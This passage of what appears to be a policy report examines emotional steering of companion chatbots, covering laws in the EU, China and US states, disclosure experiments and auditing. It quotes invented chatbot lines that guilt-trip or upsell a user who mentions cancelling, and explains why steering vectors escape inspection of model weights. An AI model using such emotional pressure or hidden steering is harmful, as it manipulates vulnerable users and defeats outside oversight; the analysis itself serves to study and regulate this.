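A first test, suggested by the therapeutic alliance, is whether the warmth serves a goal the user has chosen. If someone uses an app to sleep better, the company should judge the app by how well they sleep, not by how long they use it.

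A caring app also makes it easier to turn to other people. It should end at some point, or at least stop prompting people to come back. Therabot stopped sending reminders after four weeks but let people keep using it. Flourish is better at encouraging outside contact than at letting users leave, because it rewards them with badges and streaks for coming back. Requiring a planned ending would be too strict for some companion apps, since a housebound widow may reasonably want company for years. Her app should be easy to leave and should help her keep the human contact she has.

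De Freitas proposes asking whether a feature supports users or makes it harder for them to leave, and whether it works by comforting them or by making them feel responsible for the chatbot. One can add that the app should not sell anything to a person in distress or become warmer when a subscription is about to end.

Suppose a man starts using a wellbeing app because he can't sleep after his marriage ends. Six weeks later, he writes at midnight that he has slept well for three nights, his sister has invited him for the weekend, and he may cancel his subscription. The table contains an assessment of each sentence in a made-up chatbot reply.

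| Sentence | Judgement |
|---|---|
| "Three good nights is real progress, and you did it by sticking to your routine." | Care: it measures progress by his own goal and gives him the credit |
| "Are you sure you're ready for a whole weekend of your sister's questions?" | Unclear: it could be a sensible concern or a way to keep him at home |
| "You never have to explain yourself to me." | Exploitation: it makes his sister look like worse company |
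| "I'll be so lonely without our midnight talks." | Exploitation: it makes him responsible for the chatbot's feelings |
| "Annual members save 40% if they join tonight." | Exploitation: it puts pressure on a tired man who has just said he may leave |

The second sentence is the hardest to judge, because a good therapist might ask the same thing if his last visit to his sister ended in a crisis. We can't tell from one conversation why the chatbot asked, but the company's records could show it. If the chatbot questions people's weekend plans much more often when they mention cancelling the service, concern for them is probably not the reason.

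A better reply would be just as warm. It would keep the first sentence, wish him a good weekend, suggest what to do and who to ring if the bad nights return, and tell him how to cancel. But a company might struggle to get this reply with a single warmth setting. Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on relationship-seeking as a whole, so turning it up could strengthen both the kindness in the first sentence and the neediness in the fourth. A company that wanted only the kindness would need a vector made from examples of kindness without neediness.

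## Which laws reach emotional manipulation by a chatbot?

The main laws on chatbots regulate what a chatbot says or how it affects people, and none of them mentions steering vectors. A company is therefore as responsible for a plea that comes from a vector as for one it wrote into a system prompt. The laws differ in whom they protect and what a regulator has to prove.

Suppose a man tells his wellbeing app that he might cancel. The company's software detects the word "cancel" and raises the strength of the emotional steering, and the chatbot replies, "I'll be so lonely without our midnight talks." Whether this is illegal depends on where he lives and, in much of the United States, on whether he is an adult.

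### The European Union: a broad ban with a high threshold

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban applies to companies that supply or use these systems, so a start-up that adds its own steering vector to an open-weight model can't blame the model's developer.

The main ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To apply it to the man's case, a regulator would have to show four things:

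1. The company's system used such a technique.
2. The technique appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision.
3. He made a decision he would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

"Manipulative" fits better than "subliminal", since the company timed the plea to the moment the man thought of leaving. Being hidden doesn't make a steering vector subliminal, because it acts on the model and the man can read every word of the reply.

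The company could not avoid the ban just by saying that it meant no harm, because the ban covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission also accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. This matters for a company whose chatbot came to act needy through months of product tests.

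The biggest obstacle is proving significant harm. Paying for another month's subscription or staying up late is unlikely to count. The Act recognises harm that accumulates over time, which fits companion apps, but a regulator would need evidence of it. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased attachment without measurably affecting emotional health, and a company would cite that result in its defence.

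A second ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A man whose marriage has just ended is vulnerable in the ordinary sense, but it isn't clear that the Act's definition covers him. This ban also requires significant harm.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000.

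Since 2 August 2026, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the Act have required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies don't have to say how they set a chatbot's tone. They must also tell people when they use emotion recognition, but the Act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a voice. A company whose app adjusts its warmth to how sad someone sounds therefore has to disclose the emotion recognition, but not if the app infers sadness only from typed messages.

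An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, may fit the man's case better. It bans businesses from using undue influence to sway consumers' decisions about buying or keeping a product. A regulator has to show that the pressure significantly impaired his freedom of choice and was likely to change his decision, but not that he suffered significant harm. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a user's attachment to a chatbot as the kind of power over a consumer that the directive covers.

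The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal more directly with manipulative and addictive design, and in its work programme it scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so it does not yet bind anyone.

In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, mainly for processing people's data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages. The case did not depend on how the chatbot talked to users.

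### China: a ban on inducing dependence

China's Interim Measures for AI services that act like humans, in force since 15 July 2026, come closest to a general law on emotional manipulation by chatbots. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures apply to services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and education, and probably do not apply to providers outside China.

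The rules forbid companies from emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm the users' rights and interests. They also forbid excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. It is unclear from this account whether a regulator must show all of these effects together. A separate, simpler rule forbids companies from designing services to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction.

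These rules protect adults as well as children. When a user asks to leave, the company must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to obstruct the exit. This requirement would cover the man's case if his message counts as a request to leave. It would also cover the "one more thing" hint, the most effective farewell tactic in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. A regulator would not have to decide whether the hint was emotional or did any harm.

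The rules ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other services of this kind.

A company must also submit a safety assessment before launch, after significant technical changes, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that it has done so. The assessment covers training data, how long people use the service and how the company handles emergencies. Latham & Watkins do not list the settings that control a chatbot's tone among the required contents, so a company might be able to complete the assessment without mentioning a steering vector.

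The definition of "emotional interaction" could also leave a gap. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed while the rules were still a draft. An exchange would count if it met at least two of three criteria: the system recognises the user's emotions, those emotions affect its replies, and it has a structured empathetic style. A system that steers according to each user's mood would meet all three. A chatbot with the same high warmth setting for everyone might meet only the last and so fail the test, even though the steering trial showed that a fixed setting is enough to increase attachment.

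When users show signs of excessive dependence, the rules require companies to remind them that the content comes from an AI. Companies therefore have a legal reason to build detectors of dependence, which they could also misuse.

The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, they run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000), with the highest reserved for violations that endanger life or health and have harmful consequences. The authorities can also suspend a service, which is a much stronger deterrent for a large company.

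### The American states: mostly rules for minors

At the start of September 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

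All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. They give adults little other protection. New York's 2025 law, for example, requires companies to remind users that they are talking to an AI at least once a day and during chats that last more than three hours, according to the New York State Senate.

Ten of the twelve laws add protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependence. Washington's law, one of the more specific, requires companies to try to prevent chatbots from using manipulative techniques to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*). Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026) gives the examples of prompting a minor to come back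 for emotional support, praising them excessively and imitating a romantic relationship. The duty applies if the company knows the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors.

A company that steers its chatbot to act needier with a user it knows is a minor would struggle to claim that it took reasonable measures to prevent that behavior. The steering settings would be the best evidence against the company, but only if people outside it could see them.

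Connecticut is stricter. Tobey and colleagues report that companies there may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar test in 2025, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and promised to develop another.

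### California regulates the process

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Newsom did sign, requires a notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, and reminders every three hours for users the company knows are minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't regulate tone, so a chatbot could plead with every departing user without violating it.

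Its successor, known as Adam's Law, goes much further for minors. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and the main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child, among other things:

- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- encouraging reliance on it for emotional support
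- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for purchases as a way to maintain the relationship

The law deletes the 2025 rules for minors without keeping them in force until the new ones begin. Since most California laws take effect on 1 January, companies may have no specific duty in the first half of 2027 to remind children to take breaks.

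Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risks of its "design, configuration, and operation" for children. Steering strength is part of a chatbot's configuration, but it is less clear whether raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 would be a substantial modification. The law defines that as an update that materially changes a chatbot's functionality or performance, and a company could argue that a change in tone affects neither.

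Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, without proving harm. For a single violation affecting 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million if negligent and $150 million if intentional. A record showing that the company deliberately made the chatbot needier could triple the penalty. Families who sue must prove actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

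Independent audits start by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps, including those whose farewells De Freitas and colleagues found most manipulative.

### New York regulates what the chatbot says

New York's newest law, S9051B, directly regulates what a chatbot says. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to any generative AI system with a text or voice interface that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, so it covers general assistants as well as companions. The exceptions include customer service and research tools that cannot discuss anything else.

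The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines twelve chatbot features as unsafe for minors. They include suggesting that the chatbot experiences human emotions, implying a personal relationship, making emotional appeals, flattering the user and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Another is using personal information that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

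The definition applies to features that produce such replies "at any point" in an interaction, so the attorney general does not have to prove intent, harm or a pattern. Each violation can cost up to $25,000, and a court can order a company to destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

This law covers emotional steering more fully than any of the others because it applies whatever method a company uses. The banned features resemble the relationship-seeking behaviour that Kirk and colleagues trained their vector to produce, so turning that vector up for a minor would make violations more frequent. However, ordinary assistants were already fairly relationship-seeking in 2025, so many may break the law without any steering.

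Steering could also help companies comply. A company could use a negative steering strength for minors and a positive one for adults. It would still need other safeguards, because a negative strength makes emotional replies less common but does not prevent all of them.

The law also affects adults, because a company may offer these features only after checking that a user is not a minor. A user's own statement that they are over 18 is not enough, and adults who refuse the check get the child's version. California's law has a similar effect, since a company that does not determine users' ages must extend the children's protections to everyone.

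Both states restrict chatbots' memory for minors. The steering trial only weakly supports these restrictions, because adding a memory made little difference to attachment among adults. It more strongly supports the limits on simulated emotion and personal relationships.

### Mental-health chatbots

Tobey and colleagues count at least eight other state laws that deal only with mental-health chatbots, beginning with those in Nevada, Utah and Illinois. These laws mainly prohibit companies from presenting a chatbot as a licensed professional. Illinois also bars AI from conducting therapy by itself.

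Utah's law, in force since May 2025, regulates advertising by mental-health chatbots. A chatbot that promotes a product in conversation must identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. The company may not choose which products to advertise, or how to present the advertisements, based on what a user has told the chatbot.

The rule bars a company from using a user's messages to decide whether to show an advertisement, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. The company could therefore offer the man an annual plan because he had just mentioned cancelling. The law forbids tailoring, however, so the company could not rewrite the offer around his loneliness. The rule probably does not cover a warmer tone in the messages before the offer.

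### The Federal Trade Commission and older consumer law

No US federal law specifically addresses emotional manipulation by chatbots, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices of almost any kind. Its powers cover adults and apply regardless of the technology used.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to many people can be substantial, so unwanted renewals across a million subscribers might qualify. But under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The agency would have a stronger case if it could show that the chatbot's pleading cost people money or damaged their health.

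Deception requires a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A chatbot's "I'll be so lonely" could qualify if users believed it and renewed their subscriptions because of it. The company would reply that everyone knows a chatbot has no feelings. The steering trial is evidence against that reply, because a month with a warm version made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI assistants are really conscious, though most still doubted it.

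The FTC also enforces a federal law that requires online subscriptions to have a simple way to cancel. A chatbot might break that law if it made people argue with it before they could cancel, but probably not if it pleaded with them to stay while giving them a working cancel button.

Singer and Sheehan note that the FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how several leading chatbots affect children. States have similar consumer laws. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Such cases may do more than the new statutes to establish what companies owe adult users.

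### Adults have less protection than children

The table applies the laws to a chatbot that tells someone who is trying to cancel, "I'll be so lonely without our midnight talks". The results are predictions, because courts have barely tested the new rules on manipulation.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | If the user is an adult | If the user is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Legal unless significant harm is likely | The same threshold, but age counts as a vulnerability |
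| China's Interim Measures | In force | Probably illegal | Probably illegal, and virtual partners are banned |
| California's 2025 law | In force | Legal | Legal |
| Adam's Law, California | Main duties from July 2027 | Legal, unless the company treats everyone as a child | Illegal if the company failed to take reasonable measures |
| Washington's law | From 2027 | Legal | Probably illegal on the same condition |
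| New York's S9051B | From 1 January 2027 | Legal after an age check | Illegal |
| FTC's general powers | In force | Possibly illegal if it costs people money | The same, though children are easier to mislead |

Nearly all the experiments on warmth and farewells tested adults, while the strictest American rules protect only minors. Lawmakers have some good reasons to treat minors differently, since children have less experience of being manipulated and adults have a stronger claim to choose a chatbot that says it loves them. But adults can be guilt-tripped too, and one who agrees to an affectionate character hasn't necessarily agreed to let the company make it more affectionate when he tries to cancel. A rule against obstructing exits, like China's, would protect him from that without restricting his choice of companion.

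### Objections to regulating a chatbot's manner

Many critics say that the rules are too vague. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) that companies need objective requirements they can test. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection and AI, told the Associated Press that New York's law does not clearly separate ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, gives one of the Forum's examples, in which a child confides in a chatbot and it replies that it is proud of them for doing so. A regulator could see that reply as ordinary encouragement or as illegal flattery.

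The objection is strong against New York's law, where one sentence could be a violation. It is weaker against California's, which bans only disproportionate praise and requires reasonable measures. Regulators could also limit how often a chatbot shows a given behaviour across many test conversations, since researchers have already scored relationship-seeking and manipulative farewells this way. A rate is easier to define fairly than a forbidden sentence, and it would show how a steering vector changes a chatbot's overall behaviour.

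Free-speech challenges are a more serious legal threat to these laws. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says New York's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not shown that the games caused harm. A state defending a ban on simulated emotion would also need to show evidence of harm, and there is little evidence on minors.

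States could reply that they are regulating a product's design, not anyone's opinions. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The parties settled before any higher court ruled on the question. Emotional steering may be easier to regulate than most chatbot output, because a company that raises a number when users try to leave expresses little of a message. New York's ban on a chatbot's "personal opinions" looks much harder to defend.

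Rules might also take away support that people value. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that companions give people a safe place to explore parts of their personality and offer students tutoring without judgement. A rule against unprompted questions about feelings could stop a chatbot from checking on a teenager who suddenly seems upset. In another example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. New York's memory rule may stop the chatbot from warning the child.

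California avoids the peanut problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety, and New York could do the same. The wider objection is stronger against some rules than others. The benefits found in experiments seem to come from feeling heard and from useful suggestions, and a chatbot can offer both without claiming feelings or pleading with anyone. Users would therefore lose very little from a ban on false claims of loneliness, but they might lose something useful from a ban on emotional questions.

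Companies complain that they face a patchwork of rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), ITIF warns that such a patchwork would complicate compliance without protecting children well, and recommends parental controls and narrower safeguards instead. The burden is real for a small company, particularly because California requires evidence of a good process while New York requires good output. But a large company can adopt the strictest rule everywhere or change its settings by state. Emotional steering makes the second option easy, so companies that use it have little basis for complaining that they cannot vary a chatbot's tone. A single federal law would be simpler, but Congress has not passed one.

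Another concern is the influence of companies and advocacy groups on these laws. Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against California's 2025 chatbot bills and related measures, according to an advocacy group cited in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the resulting law "basically a Nothing Burger". According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, he later praised New York's as the strongest in the country, though his organisation had helped to develop it.

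McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Companies know their products better than legislators do, and some of the exemptions they want are sensible, such as those for customer service. Exempting general assistants would be a much bigger concession, because people who want companionship or emotional support from AI mostly turn to them. A law limited to products marketed as companions would miss most of the conversations it was meant to cover.

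## Does telling users protect them?

The new state laws give American adults little protection beyond a notice that the chatbot is an AI. A company that steers its chatbot could tell users much more. The table shows four possible notices for an invented companion called Mia.

| Notice | Example |
|---|---|
| AI label | "Mia is an AI." |
| Tone notice | "We control how affectionate Mia sounds." |
| Purpose notice | "We chose this level because more people renewed their subscriptions with it." |
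| Change notice | "We made Mia more affectionate on 3 May." |

Most notices in use are AI labels, and they are also what researchers have tested most.

### Most people already know it is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o that supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

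The messages moved people's support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96), although 94.6% of the people who saw it believed it. The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which people may find credible whoever wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label might matter more for personal, human-sounding appeals.

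Labels do no better in live conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The experiment ran the week before the EU's disclosure rule took effect. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among people who saw a prominent one before and during the chat. In both groups, 98 to 99% knew they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of the people without a label wrongly remembered seeing one.

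Users of companion apps probably don't need to be told that they are talking to an AI either. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few users are unaware of it, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. Karpas compares companions to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that needed feeding. Its owners knew it wasn't alive and became attached to it anyway. In the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), De Freitas describes a study in which companion app users said they felt closer to their AI than to a close human friend.

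Users also can't learn from an AI label whether "I missed you" is true, which is a more important question. Participants in the steering trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI, but a month with a warm version still made them somewhat more inclined to believe that AI assistants are conscious.

### Could reminders do harm?

Some laws, including those in New York and California, require companies to remind users during long conversations that they are talking to a chatbot. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, argue in an opinion paper that these reminders may be useless or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their reasoning.

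People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding makes people feel closer, so reminding them that the chatbot isn't human could encourage them to confide more and strengthen the attachment it was meant to weaken. A reminder could also hurt someone who is isolated, by pointing out that their one source of support is not a person. The researchers fear that in extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

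The experiments with labels support the claim that reminders do little, but they can't show whether reminders cause distress, because the participants had no relationship with the chatbot. *CompanionSim* (2026) offers limited evidence about the effect on attachment. People who rated simulated companion chats found chatbots that described themselves as AI less likeable and less competent, but the paper reports no matching drop in emotional trust.

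No experiment appears to have tested reminders directly by randomly varying how often attached users see them and measuring those users' loneliness and distress over several weeks. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are probably less risky in conversations that are not emotionally intense, so a company could reasonably show them at the start of a chat and hold them back while someone is describing a crisis. A law that requires a reminder every three hours gives companies less freedom to choose the timing.

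### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group both the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. Participants in this group argued back more and rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, but they did not cut the conversation short.

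The order to hide its goal could explain part of this, since it would make almost anyone suspicious. But a much vaguer warning also worked in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). They told people that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's political views by an estimated 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

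The 48% figure may overstate the effect of the warnings. When Orchinik and Rand pooled their results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points. That suggests a reduction of closer to a quarter, although the two averages weight the experiments differently.

In one of the experiments, the researchers told some chatbots to use emotional appeals and others to use facts. The effect of the warnings did not vary significantly across strategies and topics, which is some evidence that a warning can weaken an emotional argument as well as a factual one.

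Warnings did much less for shoppers. When Salvi and colleagues told people that their chatbot would promote certain books, and marked those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels. The difference could easily be due to chance. People may resist more in politics because they have a position to defend. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued against people who had a clear view, while the shoppers had no particular book in mind and the sponsored ones suited them well enough. A subscriber thinking of cancelling is probably somewhere in between, because she has a plan but is unsure of it.

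A warning can also make people discount good advice. If a chatbot warmly encourages a frightened man to go for a hospital scan, a notice that the chatbot is trying to persuade him might make him less likely to go. Orchinik and Rand leave the effect of warnings on beneficial persuasion to future research.

### Warnings about flattery

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether a notice can protect users from a chatbot's tone rather than its arguments. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as justified. Some participants saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI. Others also read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and another group also read that this harms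 people's relationships and wellbeing.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The stronger banners slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their intention to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people felt just as understood and cared for, were no less sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. The researchers conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection.

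The evidence is a little less bleak than that conclusion. The results are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.20 standard deviations in how right people felt, which is larger than the 0.15 the researchers had set as the smallest effect they cared about. The experiment also can't show how much influence there was to remove, because everyone talked to the same sycophantic chatbot.

Still, the contrast with the political experiments makes sense. Someone who expects a one-sided argument can look for the other side, but there is no obvious way to argue against feeling understood. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through such feelings, and their banners did not change them. If warmth works the same way, a notice about it could make people more sceptical of the company without making them less attached to the chatbot.

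Recognising manipulation does not necessarily improve people's judgement either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation made participants better at spotting it. The training made them better at telling true claims from false ones only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested warnings given at the moment users needed them. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users had a browser extension in which a second language model checked each reply for problems such as flattery or claims to have feelings. Nearly all said they became more aware of the risks, but this did not necessarily change their behaviour. One participant reported putting less emotion into messages after noticing how much flattery the replies contained.

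An independent tool of this kind doesn't rely on the company's honesty, but it has access only to the conversation. It could flag Mia's "I'll be so lonely without you" as a claim to have feelings, but it couldn't detect that the company had raised the steering strength because the user had typed "cancel".

### Letting users choose the warmth

Another approach is to let users control the chatbot's tone, as ChatGPT's warmth setting does. According to Engadget, OpenAI introduced it when some users were complaining about the tone of GPT-5.2. The setting applies to both the current chat and new ones. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to prepare for a job interview. The warmer reply starts with "You've got this", while the cooler one gives similar advice in a neutral tone.

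Users can easily make that choice well because they can see everything that matters in a single reply. Choosing how warm a companion should be is harder. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions became less appealing over the month while people's sadness at the end of conversations grew, so someone who picks a setting on the first day chooses when warmth is most appealing.

The trial doesn't show that such a choice would turn out badly, because Kirk and colleagues assigned the settings. People who choose for themselves might pick a level that suits them and turn it down when it becomes tiresome. No experiment lasting several weeks has let people set the warmth themselves. An app could make the choice better informed by asking again after a month, preferably once the user has spent a few days on a neutral setting for comparison.

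The default would still matter a great deal, since most regular chatbot users don't change it. The control should also change the steering strength, or set a maximum that the company's software cannot exceed. Asking a strongly steered model to change its style has little effect, so if a company used a steering vector and its "Less" button only added a sentence to the system prompt, the button might do almost nothing.

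### A notice for Mia's users

A short notice could combine all four kinds of information with a control:

> Mia is an AI. We control how affectionate Mia sounds, and we chose this level because more people renewed their subscriptions with it. We raised it on 3 May. You can lower it here, and Mia will still remember your conversations.

The reason for the setting is the most important part of the notice, because information about purpose is what reduced persuasion in the experiments. It is also the part companies would most like to keep vague. "To give you a better experience" could describe any setting, so the notice should state the result that led the company to choose this one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a purpose notice is only as good as what the company reports, and argue that these notices should be binding and open to audit.

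The date is there because a change can itself upset users, as one did at Replika. In the Harvard Gazette interview, De Freitas suggests trying updates first on people who are less invested in the app. A company could also let attached users keep the old setting for a while.

If software adjusts the tone during conversations, the notice would have to state the rule it follows, not just a date. For example, it might say, "Mia becomes more affectionate when you say you might cancel." Few companies would publish that sentence, which is a good reason not to use the rule.

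The notice should appear when someone signs up, when the setting changes and before a payment. People would probably learn to ignore it if it appeared in every conversation.

Nobody has tested a notice like this one. A convincing trial would randomly give real subscribers either a warm or a neutral Mia, and either the full notice or just the AI label. If the notice works, Mia's warmth should increase renewals less among people who see the notice. The loneliest users should not become more distressed, and after a few weeks most people should be able to say who controls Mia's tone and why.

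Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that 70% of people with the warm version and 65% of people with the neutral one renew when they see only the AI label, and that the notice halves this gap to 2.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the trial would need roughly 11,000 people in each of the four groups, or 44,000 in total. University researchers could not easily recruit that many subscribers, but a large companion app could run the trial as part of its ordinary product tests.

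### Reasons to disclose anyway

Users would have a claim to the information even if the notice changed nobody's behaviour. If a woman knows that Mia's affection is a setting chosen to keep her subscribed, and she decides to carry on, she has agreed to something she could not agree to before. Some people would decide differently. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people keeping their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbots had pushed those books. The fall was just as large among people who had seen "Sponsored" labels, so showing a label evidently does not have the same effect as telling people plainly.

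Disclosure also gives people grounds for complaint. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, learning the chatbot's purpose made participants find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties for the campaign, while the AI label had no such effect. A user who senses that Mia has become clingy can make a stronger complaint with a dated notice, because it lets them tell a regulator or a journalist what the company did and when. Researchers could use the same dates to compare how people behaved before and after each change.

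A written statement of purpose would also help in court. It is hard to prove that an affectionate tone was deceptive, but much easier to prove a notice false if the company's own records give a different reason for the setting. But companies could use accurate notices as a defence, arguing that users knew about the steering and accepted it. The experiment with sycophancy warnings is a strong argument against allowing that defence, because people who had read exactly what the chatbot might do to their judgement were influenced about as much as everyone else.

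## How could an auditor find emotional steering?

A notice about how affectionate Mia sounds is of little use unless someone outside the company can check it. Checking is hard because a steering vector appears in neither the system prompt nor the model's parameters. An auditor could compare every parameter in the company's copy of an open-weight model with the published version and find no difference.

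The one exception is a company that uses the same vector at the same strength for everyone. It can store λv in the model file as a constant that the layer always adds, which makes the file differ from the published one. A company that varies the strength between users or messages has to control it from outside the file.

What an auditor can find depends on her access. The table uses the four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

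| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can learn about steering |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The chatbot's replies to her messages | Whether it pleads more in some situations, but not why |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as token probabilities | Whether the model in use behaves like the declared one |
| White-box | All parameters and activations | The vector, if the activations come from the live service |
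| Outside-the-box | Source code, logs and company documents | The vector, who got which strength, and the reason |

Even with white-box access, an auditor who runs a full copy of the model on her own computer will see an unsteered chatbot. To find the steering, she needs activations from the live service, or the code and records around it.

Activations also disappear quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence an AI system leaves by how fast it vanishes, and they put activations first because the hardware may overwrite them during or between requests. If a user complains in June about a conversation in April, the auditor will have only what the company chose to log.

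### Testing from outside

An auditor with no inside access can pose as a customer. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes simulated users holding risky conversations with Replika. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky decision, to create 30 simulated users for testing nine chatbots.

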